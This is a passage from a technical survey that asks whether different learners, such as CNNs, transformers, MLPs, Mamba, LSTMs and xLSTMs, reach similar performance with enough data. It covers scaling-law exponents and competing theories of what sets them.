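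Those mixtures predicted text surprisingly well. Perplexity, the exponential of loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Adding a table of 1.8 trillion tokens to Llama 2, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, reduced its perplexity from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion-parameter version with the table reached 4.42, better than the larger model alone. But when Liu and colleagues used the mixture to write text, the table sometimes supplied irrelevant words that led the model off the subject.

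The mixtures also bear on the convergence version, because some of the neural networks had trained on the same text that the table indexed, so the table gave them no new data. Adding it still closed 25% of the gap to a perfect perplexity of 1 for a network with 125 million parameters, and 12% for one with 6.7 billion. The larger networks had evidently absorbed more of the information in the table, though even the largest had not absorbed all of it. Two very different learners with the same data thus became more alike with scale, but the count table showed no sign of becoming a capable language model.

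### Convolutional networks, transformers and plain perceptrons

Betker's claim began with images, where the main architectures have very different inductive biases. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, and this builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. A plain multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes all the pixels as one long list, so it would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

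*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reviews the original vision transformer experiments, in which transformers did worse than convolutional networks after pretraining on small datasets and better after pretraining on large ones. Many researchers concluded that convolution helps when data are scarce but limits a network when data are plentiful. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) cast doubt on this conclusion. It updated the design of a convolutional network, without adding attention, until the network competed with leading vision transformers on several benchmarks.

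Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested the conclusion at large scale. They pointed out that earlier studies had often compared new transformers with old convolutional networks, and that the best transformers had also used much more computing. They pretrained an existing convolutional design, changing only its depth and width, on about 4 billion labelled images. After further training on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it performed about as well as the transformers.

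| Network | Type | Pretraining images | Thousands of core-hours (Google TPU-v4 chips) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 4 billion | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 3 billion | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 3 billion | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 3 billion | 280 | 90.45% |

The best previous result for this family of convolutional networks without extra data was 86.8%, so pretraining made much more difference than the choice among these architectures. The transformers used a smaller version of the same private Google collection, so the data matched closely but not exactly. Smith and colleagues tuned their own networks and relied on published scores for the transformers. They had also optimised the convolutional networks for this kind of chip, so small differences in core-hours mean little. Equal accuracy near 90%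 also does not rule out larger differences on other tests. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects but have only one official label, so the last few points are a poor measure of ability.

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent complicated functions and passes gradients stably through its layers. An MLP with suitable additions fits that description, and it makes a harder test because it has no bias towards images. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, pretrained MLPs on 12 million labelled images and then trained them further on smaller datasets. For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on the smaller datasets alone.

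| Test set | MLP, no pretraining | MLP, pretrained | ResNet-18, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 31.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet | 31.7% | 43.3% | 69.7% |

With enough extra data, the MLP caught up on the first three datasets. On ImageNet it remained far behind, even though it had been trained on roughly ten times as many images as the ResNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 crops of each picture raised its score to 51.5%, which suggests that it had trouble recognising off-centre objects. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the MLP, because Bachmann and colleagues shrank its pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and gave the ResNet the originals.

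The MLP also needed more than a large dataset. During training, Bachmann and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and blended the pictures. A smaller MLP pretrained on all 12 million images without these changes scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, less than the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone with the changes. A randomly cropped picture keeps its old label, so it teaches the network that moving an object does not change what it is. A convolutional network has much of that knowledge built in, and altering the pictures gave the MLP part of the bias it lacked.

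The experiments also tested how best to divide a larger computing budget between data and parameters. For MLPs, the best number of examples grew as compute to the power 0.65 and the best number of parameters as compute to the power 0.35. With 100 times the compute, an MLP should therefore have about 20 times the data and 5 times the parameters, whereas the usual rule for transformers is about 10 times each. The MLP's weaker bias increases its need for data as it grows. All the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, so they don't show whether billions of images would close the gap on ImageNet.

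Later comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers mostly agree with Smith and colleagues. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) measured how well simple probes could read finger geometry from the internal features of trained networks. When both networks had trained on the same 1,000-category version of ImageNet, the probes explained 40.5% of the variation using a convolutional network's features and 37.9% using a larger transformer's. Pretraining the convolutional network on the bigger, 22,000-category version raised its score to 45.5%, a larger gain than the difference between the architectures. Networks with other training objectives, such as learning from unlabelled pictures, did better still, at around 55%. This is evidence that the architecture matters little, but that the training objective, which is also part of the learner, matters quite a lot.

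Both kinds of network can also be poor at the same task. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same ImageNet images had to recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. The convolutional networks averaged 32.5% accuracy and the transformers 31.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some models that seem to offer a comparison were not trained independently. The *DINOv3* (2025) family includes both convolutional networks and transformers, but all of them were trained to imitate a single transformer with 7 billion parameters, so their similarity is weak evidence of what each would have learned alone. In microscopy, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found that rankings of architectures were fragile unless researchers matched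 the pretraining and the later training recipe. In *Reviving ConvNeXt for Efficient Convolutional Diffusion Models*, Kwon, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built a purely convolutional diffusion model whose image quality was competitive with that of other designs, which is a weaker result than Betker's claim that the two kinds of network produce the same images.

### Language models with a fixed-size memory

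A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context, so its memory grows with the text. State-space models such as Mamba, and the closely related linear-attention models, have a memory of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. In the simplest form of linear attention, the memory is a grid of numbers M. For each token, the network computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which holds the content to store:

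M ← M + v kᵀ

To look something up, the network multiplies M by a query q. If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with that key. But if each key is a list of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular. With more keys than that, the stored items overlap and the network returns a mixture of their values. Newer versions partly erase the old value for a key before writing a new one, and they learn how quickly to forget.

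In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia ran an experiment close to the bet Betker proposed. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 8 billion parameters on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens, with largely the same training settings. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many standard tests. They were well behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after 1.1 trillion tokens, but training on 3.5 trillion closed most of that gap. The extra data did not close the gap on a task in which the model reads a list of names and telephone numbers and then gives the number for one name.

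The telephone task is hard because copying needs memory. Suppose a model's memory holds a million bits, and a text's tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 65,536. Each token carries 16 bits, so the memory can hold at most 62,500 of them, however much the model is trained. Ordinary prose takes less room because it is much more predictable, but telephone numbers and passwords are hard to predict. Samy Jelassi and colleagues at Harvard proved in 2024 that a small transformer can copy strings far longer than any fixed-size memory could hold. In their experiments, transformers also learned to copy from far fewer examples than models with fixed-size memory did, even when the strings were short enough to fit in that memory.

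Adding a few attention layers solves most of this problem. Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers, and it beat the pure transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests. In October 2025, Moonshot AI reported a similar result for Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them per token. Three-quarters of its attention layers are linear. It did better than a version with full attention throughout when both were trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens.

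Companies have built much larger hybrids, although without a matched transformer to compare them with. MiniMax-01, from January 2025, has 456 billion parameters and uses linear attention in seven of every eight attention layers. Ant Group's Ring-2.5-1T, from February 2026, is a hybrid with about a trillion parameters. MiniMax kept the hybrid design for its M1 model in June 2025 but went back to full attention for M2. Its developers said their hybrids had scored as well as full attention on the usual tests, but at larger scale proved worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

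Transformers have their own weakness in tracking a changing state. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups hundreds of times. A person can find the ball by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each swap, and so can a traditional recurrent network. A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such transformer can answer correctly for sequences of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps.

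William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that Mamba has the same limitation as the transformer, despite its running memory. Mamba's designers kept the memory update simple enough to compute in parallel during training, which left the model unable to follow arbitrary rearrangements. Some newer linear-attention models use a richer update that recovers part of this ability. The old recurrent networks therefore have an advantage on this task over both architectures that replaced them, but they were replaced partly because their step-by-step updates are slow to train on modern chips.

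### Learning without backpropagation

Nearly all the neural networks in these comparisons learn by backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. Replacing backpropagation changes the learner more deeply than replacing attention does, and the alternatives have so far worked only at a much smaller scale, at least for training from scratch.

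Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. Each layer receives real examples and false ones, such as a picture with the wrong label attached, and adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones, so no error signal travels backwards through the network. On handwritten digits it came close to backpropagation, with an error rate of about 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, it was a few percentage points worse than backpropagation in a similar network, and neither did well. Hinton did not test it on larger image datasets.

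In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors, and then each connection changes according to the errors next to it. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of more than 100 layers this way, but on simple image-classification tasks. In other tests, predictive coding matched backpropagation in fairly shallow networks on small photographs but fell behind in deeper ones. Under some conditions, it computes nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation, which makes it less of an alternative. Its success under those conditions would show that a network can obtain the gradient in another way.

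Results on small tasks have been a poor guide to results on large ones in this field. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several update rules that neuroscientists consider more plausible for the brain than backpropagation. Many did well on handwritten digits, but they did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. If more data alone closed gaps between learners, the gap should have narrowed on ImageNet, which is a larger dataset. However, ImageNet is also a harder task.

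Evolution strategies have reached the largest scale. The algorithm makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well:

change in weights ∝ (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + Rₙεₙ) / n

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Rᵢ is that copy's score and n is the number of copies. On average, this estimate points in nearly the same direction as the gradient. If the model has d weights and the noise is spread evenly over all of them, the squared error of the estimate is about d/n times the squared size of the gradient, even when the scores are exact. A network with a billion weights would need about a billion copies just to reduce the error to the size of the gradient.

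The disadvantage is often smaller in practice. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained programs to play Atari games with evolution strategies. These programs matched a standard method based on backpropagation on most games, using 3 to 10 times as much game experience. Language models trained from scratch this way are still small. In 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a small recurrent language model, with hundreds of thousands of noisy copies at a time.

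The method works on much larger models when they have already finished pretraining. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to improve language models of up to 8 billion parameters on reasoning tasks, with only 30 copies at each step. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues had adapted models of up to 66 billion parameters using a close relative of the method, which compares just two noisy versions of the weights. This is possible because a pretrained model can learn a new task by changing in relatively few important directions. The effective value of d in the formula is therefore far smaller than the number of weights, which would make the method look hopeless. Those few directions are enough because backpropagation had already produced the necessary features.

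## Whether the learner changes the rate of improvement or only the starting point

Comparing two learners at one level of performance might show that the weaker one needs twice as much data, but not whether twice as much would still be enough at a much higher level. If the multiple stays at two, developers can make up for a poor choice of learner by collecting more data. If it keeps growing, they will eventually run out of data, and the in-practice version of the claim will be false for that learner even if the in-principle version is true.

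### How a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in data

Reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor E. When a model is large enough that only the amount of data D limits its performance, its reducible loss is roughly k·D^(−p). On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose height depends on k and whose slope depends on p.

Suppose two learners share the exponent p, but the weaker one has the higher coefficient, k₁ instead of k₂. Setting their losses equal gives the ratio of the data they need:

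D₁/D₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/p)

The target loss doesn't appear in this formula, so the weaker learner needs the same multiple of the stronger learner's data at every level of performance. If its coefficient is 20% higher and p = 0.3, it needs about 1.8 times as much data.

Suppose both learners have a coefficient of 1, but one has an exponent of 0.25 and the other 0.30. A learner with exponent p needs L^(−1/p) units of data to reach a reducible loss of L.

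| Target reducible loss | Data needed, p = 0.25 | Data needed, p = 0.30 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,150 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 4.6 million | 21.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100 |

Every tenfold cut in the loss multiplies the ratio by another 4.6. Curves with these two exponents would look almost the same on a graph covering a small range of data, so an experiment can easily miss a difference that becomes decisive with more data.

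### Translation systems with a common slope

In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as data increases in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, reports that the Baidu team found power laws in all four fields, and that better architectures moved the curves without changing their general form.

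Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, tested this more directly on English-to-German translation, with up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three designs of about 300 million parameters each. The first was a transformer with an encoder that reads the English and a decoder that writes the German. The second, a hybrid, kept the transformer encoder but replaced the decoder with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in its running summary. The third was a single transformer that learned to predict the English as well as the German, so its training objective also differed.

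They fitted the loss of each design with the formula

L = k(1/D + c)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and c reflects the limited size of the model. When data are scarce, 1/D is much larger than c and the loss falls as D^(−p). When data are plentiful, the loss levels off at k·c^p. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three designs well.

| Design | k | c | Loss with unlimited data |
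|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 1.969 | 0.057 | 0.87 |
| Single transformer | 1.817 | 0.110 | 0.97 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 | 0.97 |

These values mean that when data are scarce, the hybrid needs about 8% more data to match the encoder-decoder transformer and 43% more to match the single transformer. Developers could easily make up either difference. The single transformer has the lowest coefficient but does worse than the encoder-decoder once data are plentiful, because at this size it levels off at a higher loss.

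The result supports the in-practice version for these designs, but the shared exponent makes it look more precise than it is. Bansal and colleagues chose one exponent for all three and judged the fit good, which is weaker evidence than three separate estimates that agree. The fitted curves also begin to level off around 10 to 20 million sentence pairs, so only the smaller datasets show the slope clearly. The hybrid was half transformer, and the researchers warned that the finding might not hold for very different architectures.

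Changing the data affected the exponent more than changing the architecture did. Filtering out bad translations, or adding random errors, left it about the same. But when another model produced the English side by translating German text, the exponent fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Halving the loss in the data-limited range would then take about 33 times as much data, instead of 13 times. Random errors tend to average out, while a translation model repeats the same mistakes.

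### Architectures with different slopes

An early sign that architecture might affect the rate of improvement came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020). The paper compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same web text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a 1,024-token passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Larger transformers also used long contexts better than smaller ones. If further improvement depends increasingly on distant words, a learner that can't use them well will improve more slowly. However, the experiment varied model size rather than data, so it doesn't show how much more text an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

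Differences among transformers mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters the same, and loss changed only slightly.

In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google pretrained a wider range of architectures in the same way and found that an architecture that led among small models could lose its lead among large ones. If all the architectures improved at the same rate, their ranking would stay the same, so this is evidence that the rates differ. But Li and colleagues list the study among those that don't appear to fit a power law, which makes it hard to estimate how many times more data one architecture would need to match another.

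The largest measured differences come from chemistry. A neural force field takes the positions of the atoms in a molecule and predicts its energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. An equivariant network has this rule built in, while an unconstrained network has to learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained both kinds on up to 34 million molecular structures.

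| Network | How it handles rotation | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | learns it from examples | 0.31 | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | built in, using vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times |
| eSEN | built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

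The plain network would need nearly 1,700 times as much data to cut the data term tenfold, and eSEN would need about 22 times as much. The networks differ in other ways, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also varied the detail of the geometric features within eSEN alone, and more detail gave a steeper slope in compute. Equivariant networks do more arithmetic per parameter and use graphics processors less efficiently, but their slopes were still steeper when the researchers measured hours of training.

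Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested two ways to teach the rule through altered training examples instead, similar to the random cropping that helped the image MLPs. They trained the plain network to give matching answers for five random rotations of each molecule, which slightly raised its data exponent but left its slope in compute unchanged. They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes with random rotations. The rotations prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

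This is a clear counterexample to the idea that architecture changes only the coefficient. Learning theory allows for such cases, since a bias towards smoother targets can also change the exponent. But the usual argument, that accounting for rotation reduces the number of dimensions, doesn't explain the size of the effect. The molecules average about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. With s = 1 in the formula for smooth targets, removing three dimensions would raise the exponent by about 4%, but the observed exponent more than doubled.

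The result may not apply to language, because nobody knows a law for text comparable to rotational symmetry, an exact law that physicists already knew. The study was also small, with every model fitting on one graphics processor, and it left out ordinary transformers because they were unstable on this task. Johann Brehmer and colleagues had earlier found, on another geometric task, that an unconstrained network with altered training examples could match an equivariant one given enough compute.

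### From the LSTM to the transformer

The most detailed comparison of slopes for language models began as an attempt to explain past progress. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested well-known inventions on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then asked whether some inventions help more at larger scales.

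The researchers trained LSTMs, transformers with components from around 2017, and transformers with current components on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight change) separately for each family and adjusted it for model size. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the lowest remaining loss at each compute budget.

| Learner | Coefficient | Exponent for compute |
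|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017 components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with current components | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the current transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The exponents imply that each further 10% cut in reducible loss raises this multiple by about 55%.

The coefficients are misleading by themselves. The LSTM has the lowest, but a coefficient is the height of the line at a single arithmetic operation, which is far too little to train anything. The lines for the LSTM and the current transformer cross at roughly 10^13 operations, about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. The LSTM is behind at every budget above the crossing point.

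The study found a large difference in slope between two families of architecture, but the changes made to one of them, the transformer, after 2017 had almost no effect on the slope. Four of those changes together, including a new way of encoding word positions, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Replacing the usual optimiser with a simpler one didn't noticeably change the slope either, although it made training less stable.

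Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to about 10^22 operations, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, moving from LSTMs to early transformers would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. This figure is much less certain than the growth from 7.9 to 29, because none of the models had more than 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of their biggest runs. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, their estimate of total algorithmic progress ranged from 485 to 35,860.

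The LSTMs may also have been weaker than they could have been. They had a single layer, although a two-layer version did worse and had a flatter slope. Training carried their error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers could use all 128 tokens in a passage. Most of their other settings came from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effort might improve the LSTM's slope. But the difference might have been larger with passages longer than 128 tokens, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens.

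The experiment also measured compute rather than data. If reducible loss has an exponent α for model size and β for data, and developers divide compute between them in the best way, the exponent for compute is

γ = αβ/(α + β)

A low γ can therefore come from a low α or a low β. An LSTM might learn as much as a transformer from each extra sentence but improve less with extra parameters. It would then need a lot of compute to train, but not much more data than a transformer. The in-practice version concerns data, so the 29-fold gap in compute is not direct evidence of a 29-fold gap in data.

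### The newer xLSTM

The xLSTM is a recent redesign of the LSTM. In the version its developers have trained at the largest scale, the memory works much like linear attention, and the network can process a whole passage in parallel during training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the xLSTM with a standard transformer in 672 training runs. The models trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens and had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than any in the LSTM study.

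The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, and both losses fell at nearly the same rate as compute increased. The exponents for compute were 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer, depending on the number of tokens per parameter. A difference of 0.003 would change the ratio of the two losses by about 3% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

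These exponents are lower than those for the old LSTM, but that doesn't mean the models improve more slowly. Beck and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, and this makes any slope look flatter:

slope of total loss = p × (L − E)/L

For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values for Chinchilla give an exponent of about 0.18 for reducible loss. At a total loss of 2.5, with a floor of 1.82, the slope of total loss is only 0.048. The same formula could explain why the xLSTM's exponents are slightly lower than the transformer's. If reducible loss falls at the same rate for both, the learner with less of it left will have the flatter slope in total loss.

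The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation, not from using data better. Its memory takes less computation to run than attention, especially on long texts, so the same amount of computation can train a larger model. When a fixed amount of computation was split optimally between model size and training data, the xLSTM had more parameters than the transformer but trained on a similar number of tokens. The best models of both kinds fell close to a single line relating loss to model size. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, so a replication by another group would be useful.

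Together with the LSTM study, the xLSTM's success suggests that recurrent memory does not by itself cause a poor slope. The problem is probably how the old LSTM stores information or how it trains. The xLSTM result also makes the in-practice version more plausible for redesigned recurrent networks than for the original ones. But the xLSTM borrowed some of its design from research on attention, so its success is weaker evidence about learners that have little in common with transformers.

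### Comparing slopes from different studies

Exponents can differ more between studies than between architectures. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 using different text and a different tokenizer. That difference is more than twice the difference between the LSTM and the transformer in the first study. A researcher who compared an LSTM's exponent from one paper with a transformer's from another could therefore mistake a difference between the studies for a difference between the architectures.

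Choices about training and fitting can matter as much as the choice of learner. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of a larger compute budget should go to a larger model, with the best number of parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues, who also studied transformers, put the power at about 0.5. Later researchers traced the disagreement largely to how the teams adjusted the learning rate and counted parameters. Li and colleagues found that only 19 of the 51 papers they reviewed came with analysis code, and that most of those reporting the number of data points had used fewer than 50 for each fit. Small differences in slope, such as 0.089 against 0.093, are therefore best treated as no difference.

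### Explaining slopes by the data

Many theorists trace the exponent to the data. Natural data contain a few very common patterns and many rare ones. A learner picks up the common patterns first, and each further improvement requires learning rarer ones, which affect fewer predictions. If the pattern frequencies follow a power law, the loss will too, for any learner that can represent the patterns.

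Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, make this precise. They rank patterns from most to least common and assume that the frequency of pattern number r is proportional to r^(−a), with a greater than 1. A dataset of D examples is likely to include a pattern only if its frequency is at least about 1/D. The learner therefore masters patterns up to a rank proportional to D^(1/a) and misses the rest. Adding up the frequencies of all the patterns beyond that rank gives

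reducible loss ∝ D^(−(a−1)/a)

If a = 1.5, the exponent is one-third, so a thousand times more data lets the learner reach patterns 100 times further down the list and reduces the loss to a tenth. If a = 1.4, the exponent is 0.286, almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues first reported for transformers.

This calculation represents the learner by the number of times it must see a pattern before learning it. Zou and colleagues show that this number changes the coefficient but not the exponent. A learner that needs ten sightings where another needs one will require about ten times as much data to reach any given loss. This would make the in-practice version true for any learner that can represent the patterns and doesn't need an enormous number of sightings.

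In the theory, however, architecture can still affect the slope in model size. The theory assumes that a model with N parameters can hold a number of patterns proportional to N^g, where g depends on the architecture and is at most 1. The exponent for model size is then g(a − 1). An LSTM with a low g would have a flatter slope in compute even if its slope in data matched a transformer's. This is one way to reconcile the LSTM result with the common slope in translation.

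The force-field results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the networks trained on the same molecules but had different data exponents. A defender of the theory could reply that the networks have different lists of patterns to learn. A plain network has to learn each orientation of a group of atoms separately, while an equivariant network treats them all as one pattern. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the list depend on the learner as well as the data, so the theory would no longer guarantee a shared exponent.

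### Explaining slopes by the training process

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models have fixed exponents for reasons that have little to do with the frequencies of patterns. Their formula is

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is the width of the network, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the floor. The data and the architecture affect the coefficients but not the exponents.

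The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores for each possible next token into probabilities. Often only a few next tokens are plausible, so the network has to push their scores far above the rest. As the gap grows, softmax produces smaller gradients and learning slows. With an exponent of one-third, this part of the loss falls at a rate proportional to its own fourth power. Halving it takes eight times as much total training and makes further progress 16 times slower.

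The width term arises because a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Doubling the width halves the interference. For the depth term, Liu and Gore cite evidence that many layers do similar work, so adding layers mostly averages out their errors. The number of parameters is roughly 12m²ℓ, so with the best balance of width and depth, the formula gives an exponent of one-third for model size too, and one-sixth for compute.

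The formula fits three families of transformers well. When the time exponent was allowed to vary, fits to four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The original and corrected data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.285 and 0.366, lie on either side of one-third. But a good fit with the exponent fixed at one-third doesn't rule out 0.30 or 0.36, and Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training. The predicted compute exponent of one-sixth, or 0.167, is close to the 0.154 of Hoffmann and colleagues but far from the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small transformers. This gap could arise because small, briefly trained models have not yet reached the stage the formula describes. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, while predictions are still spread over many tokens, and later settle at one-third.

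If this account is right, any network that predicts text through softmax, including an LSTM, should have the same slope of loss against training time. The LSTM's disadvantage would have to come from the coefficients or from how its loss depends on size. The force fields don't contradict this account, since they predict numbers without using softmax at their output. The theory also doesn't cover a count table, which doesn't learn by gradient descent.

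### Steps or unique data

Liu and Gore use the same theory to argue that the loss falls mainly because of the number of training steps, rather than the amount of data. In ordinary pretraining, each step uses new text, so the two grow together and a scaling law fitted to such runs can't separate their effects. If they are right, a developer with a large and varied enough dataset could keep reducing the loss by training for longer on the same text. The apparent need for ever more data would result from never repeating any.

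Evidence suggests that unique data also matter, at least when they are scarce. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on text subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. More steps couldn't help at that point, but the runs on larger subsets had reached a lower loss. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that their plain network began to overfit when trained on many repetitions of a small dataset without random rotations. Neither result refutes Liu and Gore, because both involved far less data than current language models use. It is still unclear how large and varied a dataset must be before repeating it works as well as adding new text.

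### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Artificial data would provide the clearest test, because the experimenter can choose how quickly the frequencies of patterns fall. If the data determine the exponent, it should be 0.23 when a = 1.3 and 0.5 when a = 2, according to the formula of Zou and colleagues. If softmax determines it, it should be about one-third in both cases. The correct predictions would have to be sharply peaked. Training would also have to be long enough to reach the later stage, because under both explanations the data can affect the slope early on.

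A test on real text could fix the model and the number of training steps and vary how much of the text is unique. Some repetition would help under either theory, because a learner may need to see a pattern several times, but it can't reveal a pattern missing from the dataset. If rare patterns determine the loss, models trained on less unique text should do worse even after many passes, by an amount that follows a power law in the quantity of unique text. If the number of steps determines it, the loss should hardly depend on the amount of unique text until the dataset becomes too small to be varied.

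Researchers would need to train at least two learners on at least two tasks to find out whether the learner matters too. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, proposes looking for a reversal, in which each learner has the steeper slope on a different task. A reversal would show that the slope depends on how well a learner's bias suits the task, so no single multiple could describe how much extra data a weaker learner needs. There are already hints of such a reversal. Wang describes work by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues in which convolutional networks improved faster than transformers on artificial language whose nested structure suited them. On ordinary text, where transformers replaced older designs, the order could be the opposite.

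## Whether the learners that succeed are really different

Two learners can differ in their code, in the steps they carry out, or in the programs they learn. The claim that many different algorithms would reach high intelligence could be true by one standard and false by another.

### Three standards for sameness

Code is the least useful standard for deciding whether two algorithms differ. A programmer can write the same sorting method in Python and in C, and almost nobody would call them two algorithms. The steps of computation are closer to what people usually mean by an algorithm. Merge sort splits a list, sorts each half and merges them, while insertion sort puts items into place one at a time, so most programmers would count them as two algorithms even though they give the same result. But the count depends on how finely one describes the steps, and the computer scientists Andreas Blass,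 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in 2009 that no single definition of "the same algorithm" would suit every purpose. Learned programs matter most for how a system behaves, but they are hard to compare because they consist of millions or billions of weights.

| Pair | Code | Steps of computation | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and recurrent network | mostly shared | different, but equivalent in a special case | often similar on ordinary text |
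| Transformer and nearest-neighbour table | different | one important step in common | similar only near the stored examples |
| Language model and human brain | not comparable | different in detail, and the brain's learning rule is unknown | partly similar |

A transformer and a recurrent network can share all their training code except the part that defines a layer. Their steps differ, because the transformer looks back at every earlier word and the recurrent network consults a running summary. In one case, though, the two procedures always give the same answer. If attention leaves out softmax, its output for a query q after t tokens is

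v₁(k₁ᵀq) + … + vₜ(kₜᵀq) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ)q

Linear attention, which drops the softmax, can compute the same output in two ways. The network can compare the query with every earlier key, like a transformer, or multiply the query by a fixed-size memory, which makes it a kind of recurrent network. The two methods take different steps but carry out the same learned program, so they count as two algorithms only if we distinguish algorithms by their steps. Ordinary attention keeps the softmax, so no fixed-size memory can reproduce it exactly.

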